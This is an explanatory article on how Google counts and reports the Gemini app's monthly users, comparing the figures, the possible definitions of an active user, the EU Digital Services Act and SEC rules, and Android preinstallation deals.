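# How Google counts the Gemini app's monthly users and how it reaches them

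## What did Google announce in August 2026?

On 11 August 2026 Google announced that more than one billion people use the Gemini app every month. The app is Google's artificial-intelligence assistant, and its best-known competitor is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Users type or speak a request, or upload a picture or document, and the app replies with text, speech or an image, or carries out a small task such as booking a ride. It runs on Android phones, on Apple's phones and computers, and on a website.

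Google made the announcement twice that day, in a short blog post and an even shorter post on X. Josh Woodward, the vice president responsible for the app, wrote the blog post, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), and called the app the fastest-growing product in Google's history. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, wrote the X post. He repeated the claim about growth and added that the app is "our 14th to hit the 1B-user mark", as quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Google Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026).

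Most of the blog post is about what people do with the app. According to Google, 63% of users talk to it aloud. In one in five sessions with Gemini Live, its spoken-conversation mode, people also share a live camera feed or their screen. About 38% of school-related requests include an attachment, and on Android the app can operate more than 40 other apps for the user. Woodward also said the app has more than 100 million active users on Apple's iOS. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported the same day that the announcement did not give the number of paying subscribers or explain how Google defines a monthly active user.

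The "14th" continues a count from Google's annual developer conference in May, where Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said that 13 Google products each had more than a billion users, and that five of those had more than three billion. He did not list them. Li, in *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what’s next*, names seven of them (Search, Gmail, Android, Maps, Chrome, the Play app store and YouTube) but not the other six.

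"Fastest-growing" is harder to check because Google did not explain what it was measuring. AI Mode, a conversational mode inside Google Search, had just over 100 million monthly users in July 2025, as 9to5Google reported, and by May 2026 Pichai put it past one billion. That is roughly a tenfold rise in ten months, while the Gemini app took about 22 months to get from 90 million to a billion. AI Mode grew faster both proportionally and in users added per month, so Google's claim is true only if AI Mode counts as part of Search rather than as a separate product. Google probably sees it that way, since Pichai described AI Mode in May as the biggest upgrade Search has ever had.

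### The app, the models and the features

Google uses the name Gemini for both a group of AI models and an app that runs on them. The models take in requests and produce answers. Many other products also run on them, including AI Mode and Ask YouTube, which answers questions about a video. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, use them too, so someone who reads one has used a Gemini model without using the Gemini app. Google also builds the models into its office programs, and outside companies pay to use them in their own software.

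Google reports the Gemini app's users separately from the usage of its other AI products. In Alphabet's *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported 950 million monthly active users for the app, more than a billion for AI Mode and, in June, more than 140 million for Ask YouTube. For customers who connect their own software to the models, he reported about 22 billion tokens a minute instead of a number of users. Tokens are the fragments of text and other data that a model processes.

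The app's figure cannot be a total for every product that uses Gemini. AI Overviews alone had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May, according to Pichai, compared with the one billion Google announced for the app. The figure also cannot include everyone who uses AI Mode, which already had more users than the app in July.

The sums would still work if Google also counted some people who use Gemini only through smaller features, such as those in Gmail or a Chrome panel. Schoon raised this possibility for Gmail and Google's Workspace office programs in the 2025 article *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*. 9to5Google later wrote that the October 2025 figure "should" cover only the standalone app on Android, iOS and the web, which was a reporter's reasonable inference.

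Google wrote in the announcement that "Gemini" generates more than 150 million images a day. Since the post is about the app, this presumably means images that people make in the app. But the app shares its name with the models, which other Google products also use to make images, so the figure could include those images too.

### Monthly, weekly and daily users

A monthly active user (MAU) is someone who performed a qualifying action in a product at least once in a month. Each company chooses its own qualifying action, which might be opening the app or sending a request. Weekly active users (WAU) and daily active users (DAU) are the same count over a week or a day. A surface is a place where a person can reach the product, such as the Android app, the website or a panel in a browser. Someone who uses two surfaces should count once, since the aim is to count distinct users, but the company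 can only do this if it can tell that the person on the phone and the person on the website are the same.

Suppose four people have the app in a February of exactly four weeks. Ana sends it a request every day, and Ben sends one every Monday. Carla sends one request in the first week and never comes back. Dev opens the app once by mistake and closes it without sending a request. If the qualifying action is sending a request, the app has three monthly users, and Ana and Carla count the same although Ana used it on 28 days and Carla on one. The weekly count is three in the first week and two in each of the others, and the daily count is one on most days. If the qualifying action is opening the app, Dev counts too, and the monthly figure is a third higher although nobody has used the app more.

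OpenAI had announced a billion *weekly* ChatGPT users five days before Google's post, as SiliconANGLE noted. Google's monthly count isn't directly comparable with that figure, because a monthly count is always at least as large as a weekly count from the same month if both count the same action as use.

### The monthly figures since 2024

The August number is the latest in a series that goes back to October 2024. Google did not volunteer the first two figures, which come from a slide in an antitrust case where the US Justice Department was arguing that Google should not be able to extend its dominance in search into AI. Schoon reported both figures. Android Authority's *Google's strategy to grow Gemini seems to be working* (2025) gives the mid-2025 figures, from that year's developer conference and the July earnings call. Later figures come mostly from Pichai's remarks to investors, including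 those of February 2026 (Pichai, in *Q4 earnings call*). The last comes from Alphabet's third-quarter results, which Rijo (2026) covers in detail in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

| Date | Monthly users | Occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | Slide in antitrust case | Schoon |
| March 2025 | 350 million | Same slide | Schoon |
| May 2025 | over 400 million | Developer conference | Android Authority |
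| July 2025 | over 450 million | Earnings call | Android Authority |
| October 2025 | over 650 million | Earnings call | Pichai |
| February 2026 | over 750 million | Earnings call | Pichai |
| 19 May 2026 | over 900 million | Developer conference | Pichai |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million | Earnings call | Pichai |
| 11 August 2026 | over 1 billion | Blog post and post on X | Google |
| 28 October 2026 | "1B+" | Earnings presentation | Rijo |

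Most of these figures are minimums. "Over 650 million" means the true number was at least 650 million, and Google didn't say how far above. The dates for the two figures from the court slide are the months Google measured. The other dates are the day or month when Google made the figure public, so the measurements must be somewhat older. On the July 2026 call, Pichai said the Ask YouTube count was for June but named no month for the Gemini app's count.

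Google also chooses when to report the app's monthly users. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai credited the app with most of the growth in the company's best quarter yet for consumer AI subscriptions, but gave no monthly user figure. A few weeks later, at its developer conference, Google announced that the figure had passed 900 million. The series therefore has gaps where Google preferred to wait, and Google tends to add a new figure when it has a round number to announce.

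The rounding in Google's figures matters little over a period in which the app more than doubled its users. It went from over 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to over one billion in August 2026, a rise of about 2.5-fold in fifteen months. If the May 2025 number was really just short of 450 million, the next figure Google announced, and the August 2026 number was exactly one billion, the rise was still about 2.2-fold. If the app instead started at exactly 400 million and ended at almost 1.05 billion, the rise was about 2.6-fold.

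The increase from over 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to over 650 million in October is also too large to be explained by rounding. Even if the July number was close to 500 million, the app gained roughly 150 million monthly users in about three months. Part of the cause was Nano Banana, an image-making model that became very popular that autumn. In September, Google credited it with bringing in 23 million new users, according to 9to5Google, which is much less than the total increase.

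Google's user figures are too heavily rounded to show how fast the Gemini app grew over three weeks. Google gave 950 million monthly users on 22 July and over a billion on 11 August, a difference of 50 million in 20 days, or 2.5 million a day. The same calculation gives about 0.8 million a day for the nine weeks from 19 May to 22 July, but growth almost certainly didn't triple at the end of July. If the July figure was 990 million rounded down, the app needed only ten million more users to reach a billion, and Google would have published the same figures. The calculation would also imply that growth then stopped for eleven weeks, because the figure was still "1B+" in October.

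Rijo's two calculations from the October results show the difference. The first, a gain of about 50 million users, or 5%, since July, has the same weakness as the three-week comparison. The second is a gain of about 350 million, or 54%, over twelve months. Even if that percentage were off by several points in either direction, it would still indicate similar growth for the year.

All these comparisons assume that Google counted users the same way throughout, which nobody outside the company can confirm without the missing definition. The assumption is weakest for the first two entries, which come from a document about "Gemini" that Google prepared for a court. All later entries come from statements to investors and the public about "the Gemini app". The number of users may well have risen elevenfold since October 2024, but a comparison over the fifteen months from May 2025 is more reliable.

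As of early December 2026, the newest figure is from 28 October. In the earnings release, as Rijo quotes it, Alphabet wrote that the app "has reached one billion users", and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Pichai put it the same way. Neither version includes the word "monthly", so the figure could mean everyone who has ever tried the app, which would be a much weaker claim. However, Alphabet's presentation accompanying the release lists "1B+" as monthly active users.

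## What does Google count as a monthly user?

In its August announcement, Google did not say what a person has to do in the Gemini app to count as a monthly user, which versions of the app it counts, or when the month starts. Google published the figure voluntarily, so no regulator set the definition, whereas EU law defines some other user counts. Reporters have filled some of the gaps with sensible guesses, but a few presented them as facts.

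### Google's wording

Search Engine Journal, a trade publication about search marketing, found no definition of a monthly user in Google's blog post of 11 August or in Woodward's thread on X. Google wrote "people" in the blog post's headline and "monthly users" in its text. Pichai also wrote "people" in his X post, which PYMNTS's *Google Reports Gemini App Is Its Fastest Product to 1 Billion Users* quotes. Google used "monthly users" again in its monthly round-up, *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026).

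Until then, Google had reported monthly *active* users to investors. In *How Google Got Its Groove Back and Edged Ahead of OpenAI*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes that wording from Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2025, and Pichai repeated it in February and July 2026. Search Engine Journal noticed that the August blog post left out "active". This was probably just shorthand, because Alphabet's October presentation again listed "1B+" monthly active users, as Rijo reports. Even if Google did use a looser count in August, the stricter count had passed one billion by October.

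The word "active" is vague unless Google names the action that qualifies. Google is sometimes more specific about other products. On the July earnings call, Pichai based his Ask YouTube count on users who "engaged with" the feature on the page where people watch videos, which identifies the place and roughly the action. He was also fairly specific about one feature of the Gemini app, reporting a 40% increase in the daily users who create videos with it. For the app as a whole, he gave only the monthly total and said that daily active users had tripled in a year. In February, in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), he claimed "significantly higher engagement per user" without saying how Google measures engagement. Google must have a working definition of a monthly user to produce the number.

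The August post contains some indirect evidence about what Google counts as a monthly user. Google mentioned "active users on iOS" and said that keen users on macOS, the system on Apple's computers, prompt the app about twice as often as people on "other surfaces". So Google treats both Apple versions as part of the app and measures at least some activity in prompts. It also mentioned a growing number of "voice only" users, so someone who never types can be a user. Google did not explain how little that person can say and still be counted.

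### What reporters added

The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* gives the most definite description of the count, saying that it covers people who open the app or its web interface, "and nothing else", but it cites no source. Google's announcement supports the "app" part of this description but doesn't mention the website, and Google has not said that opening the app is enough to be counted as a user.

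The Next Web also wrote, crediting the technology site Ars Technica, that the total includes anyone who used Gemini "only once in the past month". This doesn't come from Google either, but it matches the ordinary meaning of "monthly active user". A company that required two or three uses would have a stricter figure than its competitors and would surely say so. It is unclear what Google counts as a use.

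Reporters have better grounds for saying that the figure excludes Gemini inside Google Search. Belfiore (2026), in *Ça y est, Gemini vient de passer le cap du milliard d'utilisateurs*, wrote that it covers only the app and excludes AI Mode, and Search Engine Journal excluded AI Overviews as well. Both statements fit PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, which reports that Google gave separate counts in May for the app, AI Mode and AI Overviews. These counts can still overlap, because one person may use all three products.

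There is weaker evidence that the count excludes Gemini use in Gmail and Google Docs, though The Next Web also states this as a fact. Google has not published a comparable count of people who use Gemini inside those programs. Willison wrote in January 2026 that he was "never sure" whether using Gemini in Docs or Gmail made someone a Gemini user. After a reader pointed out that Alphabet's results referred to "The Gemini App", he concluded that the figure "presumably" covers the Android and iPhone apps and the website, and thought a Google blog post from November 2025 indicated the same. His reading is probably right.

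Some press reports instead made the count sound wider. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* described it as the number of people who use the app "across its ecosystem", which probably means the same app on different devices. But two paragraphs later the article discussed AI in Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, so a reader could easily conclude that Google had included users of those products in the count.

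### Definitions that Google uses elsewhere

Google does publish a rule for who is an active Gemini user, but it is for reports that show organisations using Google Workspace how many of their own people use Gemini. Google's *Review Gemini usage in your organization*, a help page for the administrators who read these reports, defines active use to include submitting a prompt to the Gemini app and asking Gemini to summarise an email, redraft a document or organise a spreadsheet. Suggestions that Gemini makes without being asked count only if the user accepts them. A 2024 version of the page defined active users as licence holders who had used Gemini in the past 28 days. The reports still covered 28 days after an update in February 2026, according to UC Today's *Is Your Organisation Actually Using Gemini, or Just Paying For It?*.

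This rule cannot, as it stands, be the one behind the public figure of a billion, since it covers only an organisation's own staff or students and includes Gmail and Docs. But Google already records prompts to the app separately, and has reported them to administrators since August 2024, so it could count everyone who sent at least one prompt in 28 days with little extra work. The most natural guess is that the billion measures this, although a company may well apply a stricter rule in reports to paying customers than in its publicity.

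Google's privacy documents set another boundary by listing the "Gemini Apps", in the plural, that they cover. In April 2024, Google (2024) listed the website, the Android app "including as your mobile assistant", and a Gemini tab inside the Google app on iOS. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents, recorded a longer list in April 2026 that included the iOS app and Gemini in Google Messages, Android Auto, Maps and Chrome. That month Google added Gemini in "Google Built-in", its software for cars. By October the contents list of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also had an entry for Gemini on macOS.

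If the user count follows this list, it includes someone who only asks Gemini questions in Maps or in the car, whom most people wouldn't consider a user of "the Gemini app". The list is weak evidence about the count, because Google writes a privacy notice to tell people which terms apply to their data. Still, the list is Google's own, and it is much wider than the phone apps and website that reporters assume.

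### Opening the app, sending a prompt or setting a timer

The total could change a lot depending on which action makes someone a user. For example, if a billion people opened the app in a month and one in ten of them never sent a prompt, Google could truthfully have announced either 1 billion or 900 million monthly users.

A count of people who open the app would also include accidental opens. On many Android phones, a button or a spoken wake phrase opens Gemini, and people sometimes press the button by mistake or say something that sounds like the phrase. Counting only people who send a prompt would remove most of these cases, but a phone that wrongly detects the wake phrase may treat the next words in the room as a request. Google could also exclude requests that the user cancels at once, much as it excludes unaccepted suggestions from its Workspace reports, but it has not said whether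 it does.

Accidental use affects a monthly count more than a daily one. Suppose phone owners who never use Gemini on purpose each have a 1% chance of setting it off by accident on any given day. Only about 1% of them would be active users that day, but about 25% (1 − 0.99²⁸) would set it off at least once over 28 days. The 1% rate is invented, but any rare event that can make someone a user has a similar effect, because a longer period includes more people who did it just once.

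Voice commands are also hard to classify, because Gemini has been replacing Google Assistant, the older voice assistant that many people used for timers and alarms. In privacy information updated the day before the billion-user announcement, Google (2026) wrote that Gemini gets help from Assistant "for certain quick voice actions", which probably include setting timers. The user speaks to Gemini and Assistant does part of the work, so Google could reasonably count the request as use of Gemini or leave it out. If Google counts it, someone who has set a kitchen timer by voice for years can become a Gemini user just because the software on the phone changed.

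SiliconANGLE reported in August that Assistant would shut down in September on Android and on Wear OS, Google's system for watches. But at the end of October, Google still listed a question about where it saves data when Gemini and Assistant "work together", so the two may have shared some requests after the planned shutdown, at least on some devices.

### People, accounts and signed-out use

Google's headline figure is for people, but an online service can mostly observe accounts. Someone who uses Gemini with both a personal and a work account may appear as two users. Google could link some of these pairs, for instance when both accounts are on the same phone, but it hasn't said whether it tries. If it counts accounts, and 5% of the people using them have two that qualify, a billion accounts belong to about 952 million people. If 10% do, the number is about 909 million. Shared accounts cause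 the opposite error, since a family that uses one account on a tablet appears as a single user.

People who use the website without signing in are even harder to count. Without an account to identify them, Google would have to rely on something like a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. Someone who clears their cookies or switches browsers looks like a new person. If Google counts every cookie, it counts some people several times, but if it leaves out signed-out visits, it misses people who used Gemini. Without knowing which it does, an outsider can't tell whether the billion is too high or too low as a count of people.

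For a similar reason, subtracting the 100 million iOS users from the total does not show that 900 million people use Gemini elsewhere. Someone who uses the app on an iPhone and the website on a computer would count as a user of both, but only once in the total if Google has matched the two. Google also did not say whether the iOS figure is monthly.

People can also use the Gemini app with work and school accounts. Google counts these accounts in its reports to administrators, but it is unknown whether the public figure includes them. Alphabet separately reports sales of Gemini Enterprise, a platform on which companies search their own information and run AI agents. It had sold more than 8 million paid seats by February 2026. Even if Google counted every seat as a user of the app, they would make up only about 1% of the 750 million users it announced at the same time. The Workspace accounts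 that employers, schools and universities provide are a larger uncertainty, because their owners often have a personal account as well.

### Calendar months and rolling windows

"Every month" could mean a calendar month, such as July, or a rolling window of the 28 or 30 days up to any given date. Companies often prefer 28 days because the window always contains four of each weekday, whereas calendar months vary in length and number of weekends. With a rolling window, the company gets a new monthly figure every day and can announce it on the first day it passes a round number.

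The choice of window affects only the count of occasional users, since someone who uses the app every week falls inside any of these windows. A person who opens the app exactly once every 40 days has a 70% chance of being counted in a 28-day window and a 77.5% chance in a 31-day month. Among people like that, the longer window would give a count about 11% higher with no change in anyone's behaviour.

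There is a little evidence that Google uses a rolling window. According to tbreak's *ChatGPT and Gemini both cross 1 billion users*, Google spokesperson Alex Joseph said that the app had passed a billion users the week before the announcement, which would be roughly 3 to 9 August. July was over by then and August had barely begun, so a count that passed a billion that week was probably a rolling one. The 28-day window in the Workspace reports also suggests this. But Joseph may only have meant that Google finished adding up its July figures that week.

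### Which surfaces count?

In the table below, "counted" means that Google named the surface when it described the app's users, and "not counted" means that Google reports the surface's users separately. "By inference" means that the answer depends on reporters' interpretation or on Google's documents about something else. Many of the app's billion users may also use surfaces that are not counted.

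| Surface | Status | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android app | Counted | Named in the August post | Google |
| Android overlay, where Gemini is the phone's assistant | Counted, by inference | Part of the Android app in the 2024 privacy list | Google |
| iOS app | Counted | More than 100 million active users in the August post | Google |
| macOS app | Counted | Compared with "other surfaces" in the August post | Google |
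| Website | Counted, by inference | Reporters' reading; also in the 2024 privacy list | The Next Web, Willison, Google |
| Chrome panel | Unknown | In the 2026 privacy list, which does not concern user counts | ConductAtlas |
| Watches | Unknown | Assistant due to shut down on Wear OS; nothing on counting | SiliconANGLE |
| Cars | Unknown | In the 2026 privacy list | ConductAtlas |
| Televisions | Unknown | Pichai mentioned Gemini in "the living room", but not as part of the count | Alphabet |
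| Home speakers | Unknown | No explanation in August of what qualifies | Search Engine Journal |
| Gmail and Docs | Not counted, by inference | Reporters' reading; no statement from Google | The Next Web |
| AI Mode | Not counted | Separate figure, under Search | Pichai |
| AI Overviews | Not counted | Separate and much larger figure | PC Gamer |

Several of the unknown surfaces may make little difference to the total. Someone who talks to Gemini in the car or on a watch usually also has it on a phone, so they would already be counted. The Chrome panel could matter more because people can use it on a computer without ever installing or visiting the Gemini app.

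### A worked example

Suppose six people use Google's products in the same month. A sends prompts on the Gemini website from two accounts, one personal and one for work. B sets a timer by voice on an Android phone, and C opens the Gemini app and closes it. D asks a question in the Chrome panel, E has Gemini summarise an email in Gmail, and F reads an AI Overview above search results. Everyone is signed in, everyone except A has one account, and none of them uses Gemini in any other way.

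The strictest rule in the table counts only people who type prompts in the app or on the website, and each later row adds one more kind of use.

| What Google accepts as use | Who is counted | Accounts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompts in the app or on the website | A | 2 | 1 |
| The same, plus voice commands such as timers | A, B | 3 | 2 |
| The same, plus opening the app | A, B, C | 4 | 3 |
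| The same, plus the Chrome panel | A, B, C, D | 5 | 4 |

So the same month has two to five active accounts, or one to four active people, depending on the rule. No rule includes E or F, E because the count presumably leaves out Gmail and F because Google reports AI Overviews separately. But if E's employer pays for Workspace, Google would count E as an active Gemini user in its report to the employer.

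The real range must be far narrower, because almost all the users in the example are doubtful cases. Someone who types questions into the Android app every day counts under all four rules, and the more of the billion who are like that, the less the definition matters. Google has not published how many are closer to B or C.

The totals also depend on the length of the window and whether people are signed in. If B set the timer 29 days before the count and never used Gemini again, B would be a monthly user in a 30-day window but not in a 28-day one. If A had used the website signed out instead of with the work account, Google would see one account and one anonymous browser, and would have to decide whether to count the browser as a second person.

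## How do regulators require companies to define active users?

EU law defines an active user, while the United States lets each company choose its own definition and expects it to explain that definition to investors. Neither approach has so far led Google to define a monthly user of the Gemini app, but EU law has made it publish user counts for many of its other products, with notes on its methods.

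### The EU definition

The EU definition is part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. The Act calls users "recipients", and they can be people or businesses. Apple's *European DSA Recipients of Services Report* (2026) quotes the test for platforms, which counts a recipient as active after "actually engaging with the service at least once" in the period. Seeing or hearing something on the platform is enough, so someone who scrolls past a page of videos without playing any still counts.

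The DSA's test for search engines is narrower than its test for platforms, because it counts only people who enter a query and see results. If the tests were applied to Gemini, someone who opened the app, looked at the first screen and closed it might count as a user under the platform test, but not under the search engine test.

Companies must publish their average monthly number of active recipients in the EU at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. If a service averages 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate it a "very large online platform" or "very large online search engine". The service must then assess the risks it poses to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. One unusual month can bring a service to that threshold. For example, a service with 40 million users in each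 of five months and 70 million in the sixth averages 45 million.

The DSA gives companies a lot of freedom in how they count users. The Commission published guidance in 2023 on what an active recipient is, but in February 2025 Google wrote that the Commission had still not provided a method for calculating the numbers. As a result, companies count in very different ways. The search company DuckDuckGo doesn't track its users, so it estimates how many searches come from the EU and divides by the number a typical user makes, which it gets from surveys. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* puts the result at 22.2 million monthly users for the first half of 2026, plus or minus 1.6 million.

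### Accounts and sessions in Google's reports

Google explains its method in *Information about Monthly Active Recipients under the Digital Services Act (EU)* (2025), which covers July to December 2024. For most services, it reports both the number of distinct signed-in accounts and the number of signed-out sessions it could tell apart. Someone who uses Google Maps from a personal and a work account, and signed out on a laptop and a tablet, adds two to each number.

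Google makes only a limited attempt to remove such duplicates. It argues that the DSA does not require it to track individuals across devices and that doing so would violate its privacy principles. It therefore warns that both counts overstate the number of people and that adding them together overstates it further, and it advises against comparing them with other companies' figures.

The table shows user numbers, in millions, for the five Google services that the Commission has designated. The 2023 column comes from Google's 2023 report of the same title.

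| Service | Signed-in accounts, January–June 2023 | Signed-in accounts, July–December 2024 | Signed-out sessions, July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 416.6 | 459.2 | over 500 |
| Search | 364.0 | 355.7 | 424.4 |
| Play | 284.6 | 298.2 | 44.8 |
| Maps | 275.6 | 289.9 | 201.3 |
| Shopping | 70.8 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

YouTube had more signed-in accounts in the EU than the EU had people (449.2 million, by the figure Google cites). Businesses and tourists have accounts too, but many people must have used more than one. If four in five residents watched YouTube signed in, they would have had about 1.3 accounts each. At that ratio, a billion Gemini accounts would belong to about 780 million people. The ratio may be lower for Gemini, since people probably have less reason to use it from several accounts. Google's global figure also may not be a count of accounts.

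Waze, Google's navigation app, shows how a change of method can affect a total. On some surfaces, Waze records a signed-in driver as a session instead of an account. In its 2023 report, Google counted 40.5 million accounts and sessions combined and noted that it had not removed duplicates. In its report for late 2024, it counted 50.5 million and explained in a footnote that it had changed its method because signed-out sessions had duplicated signed-in ones. A driver previously counted twice, once signed in and once signed out, would now count once.

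The published total rose by ten million even though Google removed duplicates, which can only lower a count. Waze use therefore probably grew by more than the 25% the two figures suggest. Google did not say how many duplicates it removed, so nobody outside the company can work out the real growth. Any change in how Google counts Gemini users would cause the same problem, but without a footnote disclosing the change.

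### The dispute over Google Shopping

The count for Google Shopping fell by 87% between the two reports, although Google described the service in the same words both times. Its counts for flight, hotel and holiday-rental searches also fell by more than half, while the count for Search fell by only about 2%. Google gave no reason in the reports. Such large falls in several services at once look more like a change in what Google counted, or in how often Search sent people to those pages, though people may just have used the services less.

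The fall matters legally because Shopping's 9.1 million accounts are only a fifth of the 45-million threshold for designation. Google tried to get the service reclassified, but the Commission refused, and Google went to court in a case that became public in June 2026. According to MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026), Google wants to clarify how companies should calculate user numbers, and several other challenges concern the same threshold. A ruling could therefore affect how other companies count their users.

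The Commission sometimes withdraws a designation, as it did in May 2025 for the pornography site Stripchat after deciding for itself that the site had fewer than 45 million users.

### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It relied on OpenAI's own declaration that the service had passed the threshold, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had held this designation before. The Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, shows 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT, 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing.

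Companies supply the numbers on the list, and the Commission reserves the right to assess how they calculated them. For a few services, it has made its own finding instead. For example, it lists the pornography site Pornhub as "above 45" million.

The figures for ChatGPT and Google Search are also about three years apart. The 364 million for Google Search is exactly the number of signed-in accounts Google reported for the first half of 2023. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its figure of about 159 million on 27 April 2026. The gap doesn't distort the comparison much, because Google's count for late 2024 was only slightly lower. But the 364 million leaves out everyone who searched without signing in, and Google recorded 462.5 million signed-out sessions in the same period.

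A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI's figure covers only ChatGPT search, the features that look things up online, as the company states in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter is not counted unless they also use search that month. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users and adds that the Commission does not seem to have separated search from the rest of ChatGPT in its decision. The entry in the Commission's list just reads "ChatGPT", so a reader could easily take 159.1 million as the figure for the whole product.

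The Commission has previously counted the users of only one part of a service. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts (PPC Land, 2026). WhatsApp as a whole surely has far more users in the EU.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search had 11.2 million users in the EU as of October 2024, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. A year later it reported about 120 million, and the average for the six months to 30 September 2026 was about 185.6 million. Some of this growth may come from existing ChatGPT users, because OpenAI has built search more deeply into ChatGPT since 2024. A person who asks the same questions as before may now trigger a web search and be counted. If so, the EU figure is a poor guide to how fast ChatGPT as a whole has grown.

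### Gemini under the DSA

Google's report for late 2024 contains no figure for Gemini. It covers 13 services, including Pub.dev, a programming site that has fewer than 100,000 monthly users, so Google did not leave Gemini out for being too small. Google says the listed services may count as online platforms or search engines under its "current understanding" of the DSA, so it presumably thought Gemini was neither. Gemini is also not on the Commission's November 2026 list of designated services.

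Google's figures for Search could still include some Gemini use. In the report, Google describes Search as including queries that people make through Google Assistant, which Gemini is replacing. If Google treats Gemini the same way, someone who asks it a question that leads to a web search would count as a Search user. However, the description does not mention Gemini. A company can report search and chatbot use separately, as DuckDuckGo does by publishing one estimate for its search engine and another for its chatbot service, Duck.ai. The Duck.ai estimate counts only queries that involve a web search.

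The Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether the DSA covers the Gemini app. Its general statements about AI date from October 2025, when it was considering how to treat ChatGPT. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could fall under the DSA but that the Commission would have to decide "case-by-case", as quoted in The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. The Commission also said the DSA could apply to an AI model that is part of a service it has already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

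That second statement fits AI Overviews and AI Mode, which are part of Google Search. It fits the Gemini app less well, because the app is a separate product. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that researchers at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch are already using their rights under the DSA to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

The Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT seems to fit the Gemini app better. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, including by searching the web, and concluded that it qualifies as a search engine. The Gemini app also answers prompts and can search the web, so the Commission could decide that it is a search engine too and expect Google to publish a count of its EU users.

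Gemini could well have the 45 million EU users needed for designation under the DSA. It would if 4.5% of its billion monthly users lived in the EU, which has about 5.5% of the world's population. But a DSA count might include only people whose requests led to a web search, as OpenAI's does, and that number could be much smaller. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) named Gemini when it set out orders on rivals' access to Android, but those orders come from a different law and do not concern user counts.

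### What the US expects companies to tell investors

In the United States, the closest equivalent is January 2020 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. The guidance covers performance metrics outside the standard financial accounts and lists daily and monthly active users as examples. The SEC generally expects a company that reports such a metric to define it clearly and explain how it is calculated. The company should also tell investors why the metric is useful and how managers use it to run the business.

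The SEC lets a company decide what a user must do to count as active, as long as investors can tell what that is. The company may also need to disclose important estimates or assumptions behind the count. If it changes its method, it should consider explaining what changed, why, and how the change affected the figures.

Alphabet presents the Gemini figure to investors as a headline result. In a graphic accompanying the July 2026 earnings remarks, Pichai showed the app's monthly active users beside revenue growth for Alphabet as a whole (24%) and its cloud business (82%). But he didn't define a monthly active user or explain how the figure was calculated, which are the first disclosures on the SEC's list.

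Alphabet has not necessarily broken a rule. The SEC wrote the guidance for "management's discussion and analysis", the part of a company's annual and quarterly reports where managers explain its results. Earnings calls and blog posts are not part of that discussion. Companies must not mislead investors there either, but leaving a common term undefined does not always mislead them.

If Alphabet reported the Gemini app's monthly users as a key metric in that part of its filings, the guidance would call for a definition. Investors could also expect Alphabet to disclose any important change in how Google counts those users.

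## How does Android bring people to Gemini?

Google has made it easy for Android owners to become Gemini users. Many new phones come with the Gemini app installed, and on most Android phones it opens when the owner holds down the power button. Google has also been removing Google Assistant from phones, so people who used to speak to Assistant now speak to Gemini. It has also signed contracts to pay Samsung and Motorola to offer the app to their customers.

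### Starting Gemini on a new phone

By spring 2025, the Gemini app came preinstalled on every US Samsung device, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), a filing in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. Most Android phones prompt users to customise Gemini during setup, according to TechRadar's *How to use Gemini on Android*, so Samsung phones probably do too.

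On Samsung phones, a long press of the side (power) button opens Gemini by default. According to Samsung's *Why does Gemini work instead of Bixby*, this began with One UI 7, a version of the company's Android software. It used to open Bixby, Samsung's own assistant. Bixby still exists, but a Samsung representative told Android Authority at the Galaxy S25 launch that the company would focus on Gemini as its virtual assistant.

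Other phone makers have made similar choices. Gemini is the default assistant on the Pixel 9 and later models, and owners of older Pixels can download it, according to Google's *Use Gemini, your AI assistant, on your Pixel phone*. By March 2025, it was also the default on new phones from OnePlus and Motorola, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini replacing Google Assistant on Android phones later in 2025*. A long press of the power button opens Gemini on Sony's phones too, according to Sony's *Gemini app*.

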